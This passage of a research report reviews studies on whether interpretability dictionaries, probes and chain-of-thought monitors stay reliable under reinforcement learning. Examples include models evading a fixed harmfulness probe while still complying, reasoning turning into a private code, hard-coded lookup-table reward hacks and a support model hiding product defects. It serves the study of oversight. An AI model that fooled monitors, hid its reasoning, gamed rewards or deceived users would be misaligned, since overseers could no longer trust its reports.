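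The reward explains much of this pattern. A response earned it only if the correct answer was inside special tags or a box, and the original model used either format correctly in only 9% of its responses. Du and colleagues added the directions of the strengthened features to the original model's activations, without training it. It then used the required format 60% of the time, and its accuracy under the reward's strict rule rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% for the trained model. Without the format rule, the original model scored 27.5% and the trained model 30.8%. So this run mostly taught the model to put its answers in the required format, and a reward with no format rule might have changed other features.

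The change may also be larger than "about ten features" suggests. Of the features active in either the first or the last checkpoint, 28% were active in only one. The autoencoder also left about half of the variance in the activations unexplained, so it would miss any change there. Du and colleagues measured the averages at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning.

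Their method can't show whether an old dictionary stays valid after further training, because they trained their dictionary on the later checkpoints too. If reinforcement learning had created a new direction, that dictionary could have included a feature for it.

### Testing an old dictionary

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEPO*, trained an autoencoder on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model as it processed ordinary web text. They froze the autoencoder before training the model further by reinforcement learning, so the autoencoder was never trained on the later model. They then ran the same mathematics and code responses through the old and new versions of the model, so any difference came from the model, not the text.

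One measure was the cosine similarity between each activation and its reconstruction, which is 1 if the two point in the same direction. Another was how many of the 1,000 features active most often in the original model were still in the top 1,000 after further training. GSPO is an algorithm related to GRPO.

| Model | Similarity, mathematics | Top features kept, mathematics | Similarity, code | Top features kept, code |
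|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.957 | | 0.952 | |
| After training with GRPO | 0.932 | 94.3% | 0.945 | 96.6% |
| After training with GSPO | 0.940 | 94.8% | 0.949 | 97.1% |

The old dictionary still described most of the model's activity. But small differences in cosine similarity are easy to underestimate when it is close to 1. For a similarity of $c$, even the best rescaled reconstruction misses a share $1 - c^2$ of the activation's squared length. On mathematics this share rose from about 8% to 12% or 13%, so the dictionary missed around half as much again as before. (This is approximate, because the similarities are averages over many tokens.)

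These models were trained with SAEPO, which supplements ordinary outcome rewards by using the dictionary to assign credit to individual tokens. A token gets extra credit if its features resemble those in correct responses to the same problem more than those in incorrect ones. In this report's terms, that is direct pressure on the features. It might have kept the model's activity closer to the dictionary or moved it further away. Testing the same dictionary on a model trained only with outcome rewards would show which.

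### Why good reconstruction is not enough

A dictionary can reconstruct activations well even if its labels have become wrong. Suppose an activation is

$$\mathbf{x} = f_1\mathbf{d}_1 + f_2\mathbf{d}_2$$

where $\mathbf{d}_1$ used to mean "this step is a guess" and $\mathbf{d}_2$ meant "this step has a proof". If training swapped the two meanings, the autoencoder would reconstruct the activations as well as ever, and the same features could stay in the top 1,000. Both labels would be wrong. This is the equivalent of a private code in written reasoning. A complete swap is unlikely, because training changes a network gradually and later layers depend on the old directions. A partial drift in meaning is more plausible, and good reconstruction wouldn't rule it out.

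A feature can also keep its meaning but lose its effect, because training can change how later blocks respond to it. Zhao and colleagues measured activations after the model's 21st block, so their measurements can't detect such a change. In a model of about the same size, Du and colleagues found that features changed most near the output.

A reconstruction can have high cosine similarity to the original activation and still miss what distinguishes one text from another, because activations in a language model often share a large component whatever the text is. If this component made up 90% of an activation's squared length, a reconstruction containing nothing else would still score $\sqrt{0.9} \approx 0.95$. The count of top features covers only 1,000 of the dictionary's 65,536 features, or 1.5%, and an auditor looking for sabotage or deception probably needs a rare feature.

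As in the random-network control, researchers could scramble the model's weights up to block 21 and run the same text through it to see how low these two measures go when nothing the model learned is left. Without that baseline, it's hard to say how reassuring 94% is. A more direct test would check whether each old label still predicts where its feature fires, and whether removing the feature still has the same effect on the output.

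### Fine-tuning changes more features than reinforcement learning

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, compared two kinds of further training on the same base models and data. They trained one copy of each model by supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's reasoning, and another by reinforcement learning on the correctness of its answers. They then used crosscoders to compare each copy with the original. A crosscoder learns a separate direction in each model for every feature. The *normalized relative norm* of feature $k$ compares their lengths:

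$$\mathrm{NRN}_k = \frac{\lVert W^{\text{tuned}}_k \rVert_1}{\lVert W^{\text{base}}_k \rVert_1 + \lVert W^{\text{tuned}}_k \rVert_1}$$

A value near 1 means the feature belongs almost entirely to the tuned model, a value near 0 means it belongs almost entirely to the original, and 0.5 means the two models share it equally.

Most features were close to 0.5 after either kind of training. But supervised fine-tuning produced many features above 0.8 and a noticeable number close to 0, which suggests that the tuned model had largely stopped using the features near 0. Reinforcement learning produced few features at either extreme. Shi and colleagues found this difference in 4- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen models and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

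They attribute it to reinforcement learning scoring only the final answer, which lets the model keep its own way of reaching that answer. Performance on other subjects is consistent with this explanation. On a set of science questions, the 4-billion-parameter model's score fell from 78.5% to 51.8% after fine-tuning on mathematics, and rose to 89.5% after reinforcement learning.

Shi and colleagues also listed the 50 features most specific to the tuned model at each of five checkpoints. Many of the early features stayed on the list under fine-tuning, but under reinforcement learning the list kept changing until near the end of training. A dictionary made partway through reinforcement learning might therefore miss the features that end up most specific to the finished model, even though there are fewer of them.

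The crosscoders used the kind of sparsity penalty that Yu and colleagues say can make shared features look specific to one model. This probably inflated the counts for both kinds of training, so it is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Separately, the relative norm compares only lengths, so a feature with a value of 0.5 can point in different directions in the two models. A dictionary from the old model would then detect it poorly in the new one.

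Shi and colleagues also tested the effects of 50 features in the 4-billion-parameter model. On questions that only the trained model answered correctly, these features were more active after reinforcement learning. Setting them to zero in the trained model made it fail 14% to 46% of those questions, depending on the benchmark. Raising them in the original model made it answer 21% to 38% correctly. This suggests that the features have a similar function in both models, which good reconstruction could not show.

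The choice of questions weakens that evidence. The trained model started at 100% on them and the original at 0%, so any disturbance could only lower the trained model's score and raise the original's. An original model that began to guess at random would get about 25% of four-option questions right.

Developers usually turn a base model into a chat model with several kinds of further training. In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane and colleagues (2024) tested whether sparse autoencoders trained on base models also work on the corresponding chat models. They worked well for Mistral 7B and a small Qwen model but poorly for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. So an auditor can't assume that an autoencoder will transfer just because one did in another model family.

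### Using features as rewards

Except for SAEPO, the training described so far put pressure on features only as a side effect. But developers have good reason to put features in the reward, since features take little compute to read and can score qualities that an automatic checker can't verify.

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-12B to make fewer false claims, using rewards from probes rather than a sparse autoencoder. Probes are small classifiers that learn to detect a property from a model's activations. Two probes found factual claims in the model's text and flagged those likely to be false. The model then had to maintain, retract or correct each flagged claim, and two more probes scored the retractions and corrections. Prasad and colleagues estimated that scoring the first 300 training steps this way cost about $3,800, compared with about $344,000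 using a large model with web search.

The whole system reduced false claims by 58%. Only 10 of those percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims unaided. Another 13 came from the model fixing or withdrawing false claims, and 35 came from it writing more accurately after those corrections and retractions were inserted into the text.

The reward probes ran on a frozen copy of the original model as it processed text written by the new model being trained. The new model could therefore raise its reward only by writing different text, not by rearranging its own activations. In effect, the reward was on outputs, and the pressure on the new model's features was incidental.

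After training, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on the new model's own activations and used the probes to choose the best of 32 attempts. Success rates were about the same as with the frozen copy, although this test covered only one training run. The model could still have learned to write text that fooled the frozen copy. Prasad and colleagues found that learning the intended behaviour was easier in this case, but said more training might change that.

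Prasad and colleagues also compared the probes with scores the model wrote for its own attempts. When they sampled 256 attempts from the original model, choosing with the probes succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than choosing by those scores, so the activations contained information about quality that the scores did not.

Sparse features can also help before training starts. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, looked for features that distinguish the preferred responses in a dataset from the rejected ones, to predict what a model would learn from it. For a widely used open preference dataset, this pointed to a problem with safeguards, and models trained on the dataset were indeed easier to talk into harmful answers than they had been before preference training. A developer who finds an unwanted concept can subtract its score from the reward:

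$$r'(x, y) = r(x, y) - \lambda\, s(x, y)$$

Here $s$ is the strength of the concept in response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the correction. The developer can also filter the data, or add a request for the unwanted trait to the training prompts, so that the model associates the trait with the request. Bhalla and colleagues planted traits such as overconfidence in 5% of the training prompts for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. These methods greatly reduced most of the traits, though filtering individual tokens was less reliable for diffuse traits.

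These uses put different amounts of pressure on a feature. If the score in the formula is computed from the activations of the model being trained, training pushes directly on that score, and the model might lower it without losing the trait. If a developer uses the feature only to filter the data, the loss includes no score computed from the model's own activations, so the feature has a better chance of remaining a useful check after training.

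### Training against a fixed probe

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested what happens when a probe does score the model in training. The researchers used two models that answer harmful requests: Mistral 7B Instruct, and a version of Llama 3 8B whose refusals someone had removed by deleting a direction from its activations. They trained a probe on 750 harmful and 750 harmless responses from an existing dataset. For an activation $h$, a linear probe computes

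$$z(h) = w^{\top}h + b$$

where a positive score means "harmful". The models then wrote their own responses to harmful and harmless prompts, and training reduced the average of $\max(0,\, 1 + z(h))$ over the tokens. This loss is zero once every score is at or below −1. A KL term limited changes to the models' answers on harmless requests.

With a fixed probe, the loss fell to zero, but the models continued to comply with harmful requests. The average harmfulness score, on a scale from 0 to 1, stayed above 0.40 for both models and every type of probe. Newly trained probes could still detect harmfulness in the models' activations after the original probe no longer could.

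A one-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose harmful text has activations around 2 and harmless text around −2, and the probe's score is the activation. Training can shift every activation down by 3. Harmful text is now at −1, so the loss is zero, and harmless text is at −5. The two are still 4 apart, so a new probe with its threshold at −3 would separate them perfectly. In the toy model of selection, $c$ is close to zero because the shift doesn't make the model any worse at what it was doing.

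An auditor with only the old probe could not tell this model from one that had become harmless, since both would get low scores. Training a new probe on labelled examples can reveal the difference. Labels are easy to get for harmful text but much harder for a model's hidden intentions.

### Updating the probe during training

The researchers also updated the probe after every change to the model, using the same labelled responses each time. This substantially reduced harmful compliance in both models, and their general benchmark scores stayed close to the original. In the one-dimensional example, the updated probe would move its threshold to −3 after the shift, so the shift would no longer reduce the loss. The model then has to make activations on its own responses resemble those on harmless text, and writing something less harmful is one way to do that.

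A more complex detector combines 16 probes on a sparse, non-linear transformation of the activations and counts a token as harmful if any of the probes fires. At the same level of general performance, this detector usually reduced harmfulness more than a single linear probe did. Updated probes for dishonesty also worked on Qwen3-14B. On a test of whether a model contradicts its stated beliefs under pressure, Qwen3-14B's honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a linear probe and to 0.70 with the 16-probe detector.

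After this training, the researchers fitted new linear probes. The table shows each probe's AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random harmful (or dishonest) example higher than a random harmless (or honest) one. Random guessing would get 0.5.

| Training | Mistral 7B, harmfulness | Llama 3 8B, harmfulness | Qwen3-14B, dishonesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Updated linear probe | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
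| Updated 16-part detector | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

So training that acted directly on activations changed the behaviour without making the property much harder to detect. This counts against a rule that developers should never train on interpretability tools. But the probes were tested on labelled responses that came from the same source as their training data and that the trained models had not written. The result shows that the models still represent harmful text differently from harmless text when they process it. It is weaker evidence that a probe would detect when a model is about to do something harmful in a new way.

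The change in behaviour was not always what a developer would want. The Llama and Mistral models almost never refused a harmful request outright. One answered a question about how to make a bomb with a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. Many other responses, especially from Mistral, were broken text. The probe penalises activations that look harmful but doesn't specify what a good answer is. The honesty training didn't have this problem, and Qwen's responses remained coherent.

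This training also made an older explanation of these models obsolete. In the standard Llama 3 8B, deleting the activation directions responsible for refusal raised harmfulness from 0.09 to 0.76. In the models trained with updated probes, the same deletion changed harmfulness by between −0.03 and +0.07. These models avoided harmful answers in some way that did not depend on refusing, so an auditor who looked only at the refusal directions would misunderstand them.

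### Information the model has but does not use

A probe can detect a property even if the model makes no use of the direction that the probe reads. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show that a common way of fitting probes makes this likely. Their method of analysis splits the activations into uncorrelated directions. The weight that a linear regression probe gives to a direction $v$ is then

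$$w_v = \frac{\mathrm{cov}_{vf}}{\sigma_v^2 + \lambda/n}$$

where $\mathrm{cov}_{vf}$ is the covariance between that direction and the property $f$, $\sigma_v^2$ is the direction's variance, $n$ is the number of examples and $\lambda$ is the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large weights.

Suppose one direction has variance 1 and covariance 0.5 with the property, while another has variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.001. Without regularisation, their weights are 0.5 and 10, so the nearly constant direction gets 20 times the weight of the other. With $\lambda/n = 0.1$, the weights are about 0.45 and 0.01.

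Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B with the birth years of famous people. They replaced one person's activation along a probe's direction with another person's, and checked whether the model's prediction moved towards the second person's decade of birth. The unregularised probe fitted the birth years best, with an error of 0.07 compared with 0.25 for a regularised one. But swapping activations along its direction left the error in the model's predicted decade at 13.7, the same as with no swap. Swapping along the regularised probe's direction reduced the error to 7.1, and using a direction chosen specifically for its effect on the output reduced it to 6.4.

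The probes were fitted and evaluated on the same 8,000 examples, so overfitting explains some of the unregularised probe's advantage in the birth-year test. But overfitting can't explain why the probe that decoded best again had almost no effect on the output in a small network trained on an artificial task, because that experiment used every possible input up to a fixed length.

A monitor may work even if the model doesn't use the direction it reads, since a reliable correlation is enough to raise an alarm. But such a correlation is less likely to survive further training. Changing an unused direction doesn't affect the model's outputs, so even weak incidental pressure could remove the correlation. A new probe's high AUROC therefore shows that the information is present now, but is only weak evidence that it will last.

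Du and colleagues also tested whether one group of features in their mathematics model affected its accuracy. Removing a set of features linked to arithmetic lowered the trained model's accuracy on school-level problems from 35.8% to 24.2%, ignoring format, while removing a set of formatting features changed it by less than one point. But when they set the arithmetic features to a high level in the original model, accuracy rose by only about 6 points, compared with about 34 from reinforcement learning. These features stayed active throughout the trained model's answer but faded as the original model wrote. Their effect depended on the rest of the computation, which a dictionary of directions doesn't describe.

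## Can training protect or restore an informative explanation?

A developer who wants written reasoning to stay informative can either avoid basing rewards on it or train the model to put more information in it. These policies conflict because a reward for informative reasoning puts direct pressure on the reasoning.

### Keeping rewards away from the reasoning

OpenAI tries not to grade its models' reasoning, since that could teach them to leave their misconduct out of it. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* describes times when the company did so by accident, but reaffirms the policy. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper from March 2025, used the term "monitorability tax" for any improvement a developer gives up by not optimising the reasoning, so that the reasoning stays useful for catching misconduct.

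The policy's main advantage is that no grader rewards the model for faking its reasoning. But it is hard to carry out, as the accidents at both OpenAI and Anthropic show, and it doesn't protect against every way reasoning can become less informative. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that rewards on outputs can still change the reasoning, and Redwood Research worries about models inheriting uninformative reasoning from their predecessors. A length penalty can also remove useful steps, even though it doesn't depend on what the text says. Once the reasoning has become less informative, keeping graders away won't make it informative again.

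Outsiders also have trouble checking whether the policy works. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators that developers should publish. Its audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none of the three companies covers all four.

### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the answer

In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (October 2026), Anwar and colleagues argue that developers should train for monitorability just as they train for good behaviour. The obvious way is to reward the model whenever a monitor judges its reasoning correctly. However, earlier attempts at this brought limited and inconsistent gains, and it requires labelled examples of misconduct that someone has already thought of. Anwar and colleagues instead reward mutual information, the amount that the reasoning tells an observer about the output beyond what the prompt does.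 The procedure has four steps:

1. For a prompt $x$, sample $n$ pairs of reasoning $z_i$ and output $o_i$ from the model.
2. Compute how likely the model is to write each output after every one of the $n$ chains of thought, including those that led to other outputs.
3. Reward each chain for making its own output likelier than the group average does.
4. Limit how far training can change which outputs follow from a given chain.

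Let $p_{ik}$ be the probability of output $o_i$ after chain $z_k$, and let $\bar{p}_i$ be the average of this probability over all $n$ chains. The reward for pair $i$ is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\ln p_{ii} - \ln \bar{p}_i\right]$$

where $|o_i|$ is the length of the output in tokens. Suppose there are two chains, and an answer has probability 0.9 after its own chain and 0.1 after the other. The average is 0.5, so the term in brackets is $\ln(0.9/0.5)$, or about 0.59. For a ten-token answer, the reward is then about 0.059. If the model had given that answer after the chain that made it unlikely, the bracket would be $\ln(0.1/0.5)$, or about −1.61. And if both chains gave it probability 0.9, the bracket would be zero, however good the reasoning was.

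Training rewards a sample of reasoning only if it distinguishes its own output from others the model might have written. If every sample leads to the same output with the same probability, training reinforces none of them.

Training can raise the average informativeness of a model's reasoning by improving reasoning that was already informative, while leaving the least informative reasoning unchanged. That would be little help to an auditor if the misconduct is in the uninformative reasoning. Anwar and colleagues therefore cap rewards at the group's 75th percentile, so the model gains nothing by improving its best reasoning further. Optimising the plain average gave lower monitorability scores than capping in every comparison they made, though sometimes by very little.

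The method doesn't use correct answers, labels of misconduct or verdicts from a monitor, so the model can't learn from this reward to fool a particular monitor.

### How the constraint discourages a private code

The reward depends on whether the reasoning identifies the output, not on whether its words have their usual meaning, so a model could increase the reward by using a private code. Suppose a model writes "general solution" and "hard-coded answers" equally often, and follows each phrase with an honest program half the time and a hard-coded one otherwise. If training made the model always hard-code after "general solution" and always write an honest program after "hard-coded answers", the bracket would rise from zero to $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, even though the words would now mislead a monitor.

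To discourage this, Anwar and colleagues compare the outputs that follow a given chain with those the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ would have written after it:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_o \frac{\big(\pi(o \mid x, z) - \pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid x, z)\big)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid x, z)}$$

Training adjusts the weight on this divergence to keep its average near a budget $\epsilon$, which was between 0.2 and 1 in the experiments. Suppose the starting model hard-codes only 1% of the time after writing "general solution". If it learned to use that phrase as a code and hard-coded 99% of the time after it, the divergence would be about 97. Writing a different chain adds no divergence, as long as the usual outputs follow it. The model can therefore earn the reward with the least divergence by writing reasoning whose ordinary reading already points to one output.

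A limit on the model's overall mix of outputs would not do this, because a model could swap the meanings of two phrases and still write each program as often as before. Anwar and colleagues also separate the two pressures during the update, so the information reward changes only how the model writes its reasoning and the constraint acts only on the output tokens.

The constraint has two weaknesses. It applies to an average, so a complete swap in one response out of 200 would add only about 0.5 to that average, which could fit within a limit of 1. It also treats the starting model as the standard. If that model already has a misleading habit, the constraint will tend to preserve the link between the misleading text and what follows, and training can help only by making the model write something else.

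### Recovering what a length penalty removed

Developers penalise long reasoning because it costs money to generate. Anwar and colleagues tested their method on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B after 200 steps of training with a length penalty. The penalty applied only when every sampled response to a question was correct, and only to responses longer than their median length. It reduced the median length on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, from 881 to 261 tokens.

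A judge model rated each chain of thought from 0 to 4 for legibility and coverage, and the monitorability score is the geometric mean of the two. These are the results of further training with the information reward and $\epsilon = 1$:

| Test | Original score | After length penalty | After recovery | Loss recovered | Token savings kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 3.794 | 3.480 | 3.657 | 56.3% | 80.2% |
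| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 3.958 | 3.872 | 3.908 | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 3.869 | 3.628 | 3.685 | 23.6% | 72.5% |

A developer could get a similar compromise without any new training by sending some questions to the original model and the rest to the compressed one. The last two columns of the table would then add up to roughly 100%. Training did better than that on GPQA-Diamond, where the sum is about 137%, and on MMLU-Pro, where it is about 125%. On AIME the sum is 96%, and three of the four AIME runs that Anwar and colleagues report fell below 100%. GPQA-Diamond is a subset of the GPQA questions used for training, so unless the researchers removed the overlap, the other two tests are better evidence of transfer.

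The 56.3% recovery amounts to 0.18 points on a four-point scale. The judge rated even the compressed reasoning highly, so this experiment shows recovery from mild damage. The length penalty hurt accuracy much more on AIME, reducing it from 77.9% to 58.8%, and recovery training raised it only to 64.2%.

It's also hard to separate better reasoning from longer reasoning. When Anwar and colleagues applied the method to the original model, its GPQA-Diamond score rose from 3.794 to 3.844, but the median length of its reasoning rose by 44%. Guan and colleagues found that longer reasoning is typically more monitorable, so some improvement would be unsurprising. But *Monitorability as a Free Gift* reports that training with a longer context may hamper gains in monitorability even when it improves performance.

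High scores for legibility and coverage don't show that the model uses its reasoning, so Anwar and colleagues looked for passages that changed the probability of the model's own final answer by more than 10 percentage points. On GPQA-Diamond, recovery training raised the share of chains with at least one such passage from 37.4% (95% interval 30.8% to 43.9%) to 41.9% (34.8% to 49.0%). The intervals overlap so much that the increase could easily be due to chance.

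### Is the reasoning better, or the behaviour?

Anwar and colleagues also tried to restore a 7-billion-parameter model whose reasoning had become uninformative under pressure from a monitor. The share of its hacks that a monitor detected rose from 1.4% to 37.4%, with false alarms on 3.9% of the other responses. Training without the constraint raised detection further, to 54.5%, but false alarms rose to 20.1%. Across all the runs, about 77% of the monitor's flags were correct with the constraint and 23% without it. (Part of that gap arises because the unconstrained models hacked less often, which left fewer hacks to flag.)

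The result depends on the budget. Anwar and colleagues chose a budget of $\epsilon = 0.4$ using measurements taken during training, before the final test. With a budget of 0.5, false alarms averaged 14.9% and varied a lot between runs.

The model's behaviour also changed. Its hacking rate fell from 86.3% to 26.6%, and its share of correct programs rose from 11.2% to 48.6%, although correct programs earned no extra reward. Anwar and colleagues distinguish *revelation*, in which the model behaves as before but its reasoning now shows that behaviour, from *replacement*, in which both the reasoning and the behaviour change. The reward does not inherently favour either one, because an openly described hack and an honestly described solution can be equally predictable from the reasoning. The outcome therefore depends on which is easier for the starting model to reach.

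Replacement seems to have been easier here. That's good for users, but it complicates the measurement, because the 37.4% refers to a smaller and possibly different set of hacks. The remaining hacks might be the ones that were always easiest to detect.

A customer-support model that had learned to conceal product defects provides a better comparison. After recovery training, its rate of denying known defects fell from 55.6% to 24.5%, and a monitor's detection of the denials rose from 39.5% to 93.1%. When the researchers counted only scenarios in which the model sometimes lied both before and after training, detection still rose from 38.6% to 92.6%, so a change in which scenarios produced lies can't explain the improvement. But the denial rate was unstable, reaching 14.1% after 500 steps before rising again by step 700.

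Monitorability also improved in one case where behaviour hardly changed. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 gave unsafe answers on the safety benchmark SORRY-Bench 21.9% of the time before training and 22.8% afterwards. A small monitor's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe cases, rose from 61.3% to 66.1%. A probe on the model's activations improved by a similar amount, from 68.5% to 73.6%. This is the clearest evidence that the method can make reasoning more informative without making the model better behaved, though the gains are only about five percentage points.

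### Can a model satisfy the reward superficially?

A model can learn to score well on any measure of a good explanation without explaining anything. When the measure is mutual information, the simplest trick is to copy the answer into the reasoning. In their earlier paper on information theory, Anwar and colleagues tested whether GPT-OSS-120B would learn to do this. They trained it with the information reward under an ordinary prompt, under one that disclosed that the evaluator rewards predictable answers, and under one that explained the formula and how to exploit it.

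At least two copies of the answer appeared in 3.8% of chains under the ordinary prompt, 55.1% when the prompt disclosed the goal and 26.0% when it explained the formula. The measured information rose only from 0.051 to 0.064 and 0.058, respectively, and a judge found deliberate gaming in about 1% of cases. Copying raises the measure little because the formula compares chains with one another, and repeating the answer doesn't distinguish a chain if the others lead to the same answer. Copying still did some harm, since coverage fell from 3.81 to 3.52 when the prompt disclosed the goal.

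A more basic problem is that reasoning can predict an output perfectly and still leave out its cause. In the thyroid experiment by Bürger and colleagues, the model used the patient's sex without mentioning it. The information reward would favour reasoning that pointed clearly to the diagnosis, but it would be no higher if the reasoning also mentioned that sex had influenced the choice. The reward trains monitorability, and it improves faithfulness only if the two coincide.

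No outside group seems to have published a test of the October 2026 method. Experiments with other rewards suggest that the details matter a lot. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to decide when an assistant should speak up in a group conversation. A correct decision earned a 30% bonus if cutting the reasoning short would have changed the decision. The bonus did not make decisions depend more on the reasoning.

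Mendi and Bent suggest that one reason is that a model could earn the bonus by depending on the *presence* of ordinary reasoning, whatever it contained. Cutting the reasoning short changed many decisions, but replacing the missing part with meaningless filler of the same length changed even more. The information reward is less vulnerable to this problem because it compares one real chain with others for the same prompt. Results also varied more between repeated runs with the same reward than between different rewards, which is a reason for caution about every small experiment of this kind.

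Combining a reward for faithfulness with one for correctness has caused other problems. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) describes image-and-text models that were rewarded only for correct answers with consistent reasoning. They learned to follow helpful captions added to the prompts instead of judging which information was valid. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), correctness stagnated and faithfulness improved more slowly when the two rewards were added together. A separate training stage with no task reward, as in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, avoids that conflict, though the earlier paper by Anwar and colleagues combined information and task rewards successfully.

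The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that faithfulness is difficult to improve once lost. It cites a study in which prompting with examples, fine-tuning and editing activations all brought marginal gains that didn't carry over between benchmarks. This is consistent with the recovery results, because a text can come to predict behaviour better without accurately describing what causes it.

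### Changing the update instead of the reward

Besides leaving the reasoning alone or rewarding it, developers may be able to change how the model learns from the reward on its answers. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) do this in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, keeping the ordinary reward itself. They want information to travel from the prompt to the reasoning and then to the answer, but ordinary training strengthens a direct route from the prompt to the answer whenever that route earns reward.

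One of their methods blocks the answer's attention to the prompt while computing the update, so the model has to learn to produce the answer through its reasoning. Another, CoT Gradient, leaves the computation unchanged but lets only the positions in the reasoning directly update the parameters. The idea resembles Tutek and Šnajder's work on attention, which also blocked another way for the model to reach its answer, without scoring the explanation.

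Jia and colleagues trained small Gemma models to repair programs and rewarded them for passing visible tests. The models learned to write lookup tables containing the expected answers. After ordinary training, their reasoning almost never showed the tables. With CoT Gradient and two of the other methods, it showed them much more often, but the models kept writing them. The measure counted lookup code in the reasoning, so a model could score well by drafting the table there without describing it as a hack, though the draft would still be enough for a monitor to catch it.

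In a more impressive test on new problems, Jia and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics without hints, then added wrong hints to the test questions. CoT Gradient and ordinary training produced similar accuracy without hints, and both models followed the wrong hints about equally often. As ordinary training went on, the model's reasoning became less likely to reflect the hints it followed. With CoT Gradient, the reasoning still reflected the hint in about 90% of the responses that followed one, by the looser of two measures. So the change in the update kept the hints' influence visible even though training had included no hints. However, one of the four methods, which blocks only the learning signal between answer and prompt, failed on the programming task.

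### Later training

None of these experiments shows that the improvement lasts. Anwar and colleagues leave open whether it would survive further training or renewed pressure to evade a monitor. They induced the monitoring failures they repaired, so they also haven't tested whether the improvement extends to failures that arise naturally in stronger models.

The toy model of selection gives a reason to doubt that recovery training offers lasting protection. Recovery training changes the trained model's current mix of candid and silent reasoning, but it doesn't remove a penalty on candour, $\varepsilon$, from later training. The protection would last only if recovery training also made the model worse at its tasks when it doesn't reason candidly, which would raise $c$. The weak results on consequential passages provide little evidence of this effect.

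The order of training stages therefore matters, because the same pressures can undo the recovery if more reinforcement learning follows it. Leaving recovery until last benefits the released model, but the monitor then reads less informative reasoning throughout the earlier training, when developers also need to catch hacks. Keeping the information reward on throughout training, as Anwar and colleagues did in their earlier paper, covers both periods but puts constant direct pressure on the reasoning. A developer who does this should keep some monitors and test cases out of training, because a rising information score would no longer be independent evidence that the reasoning is informative.
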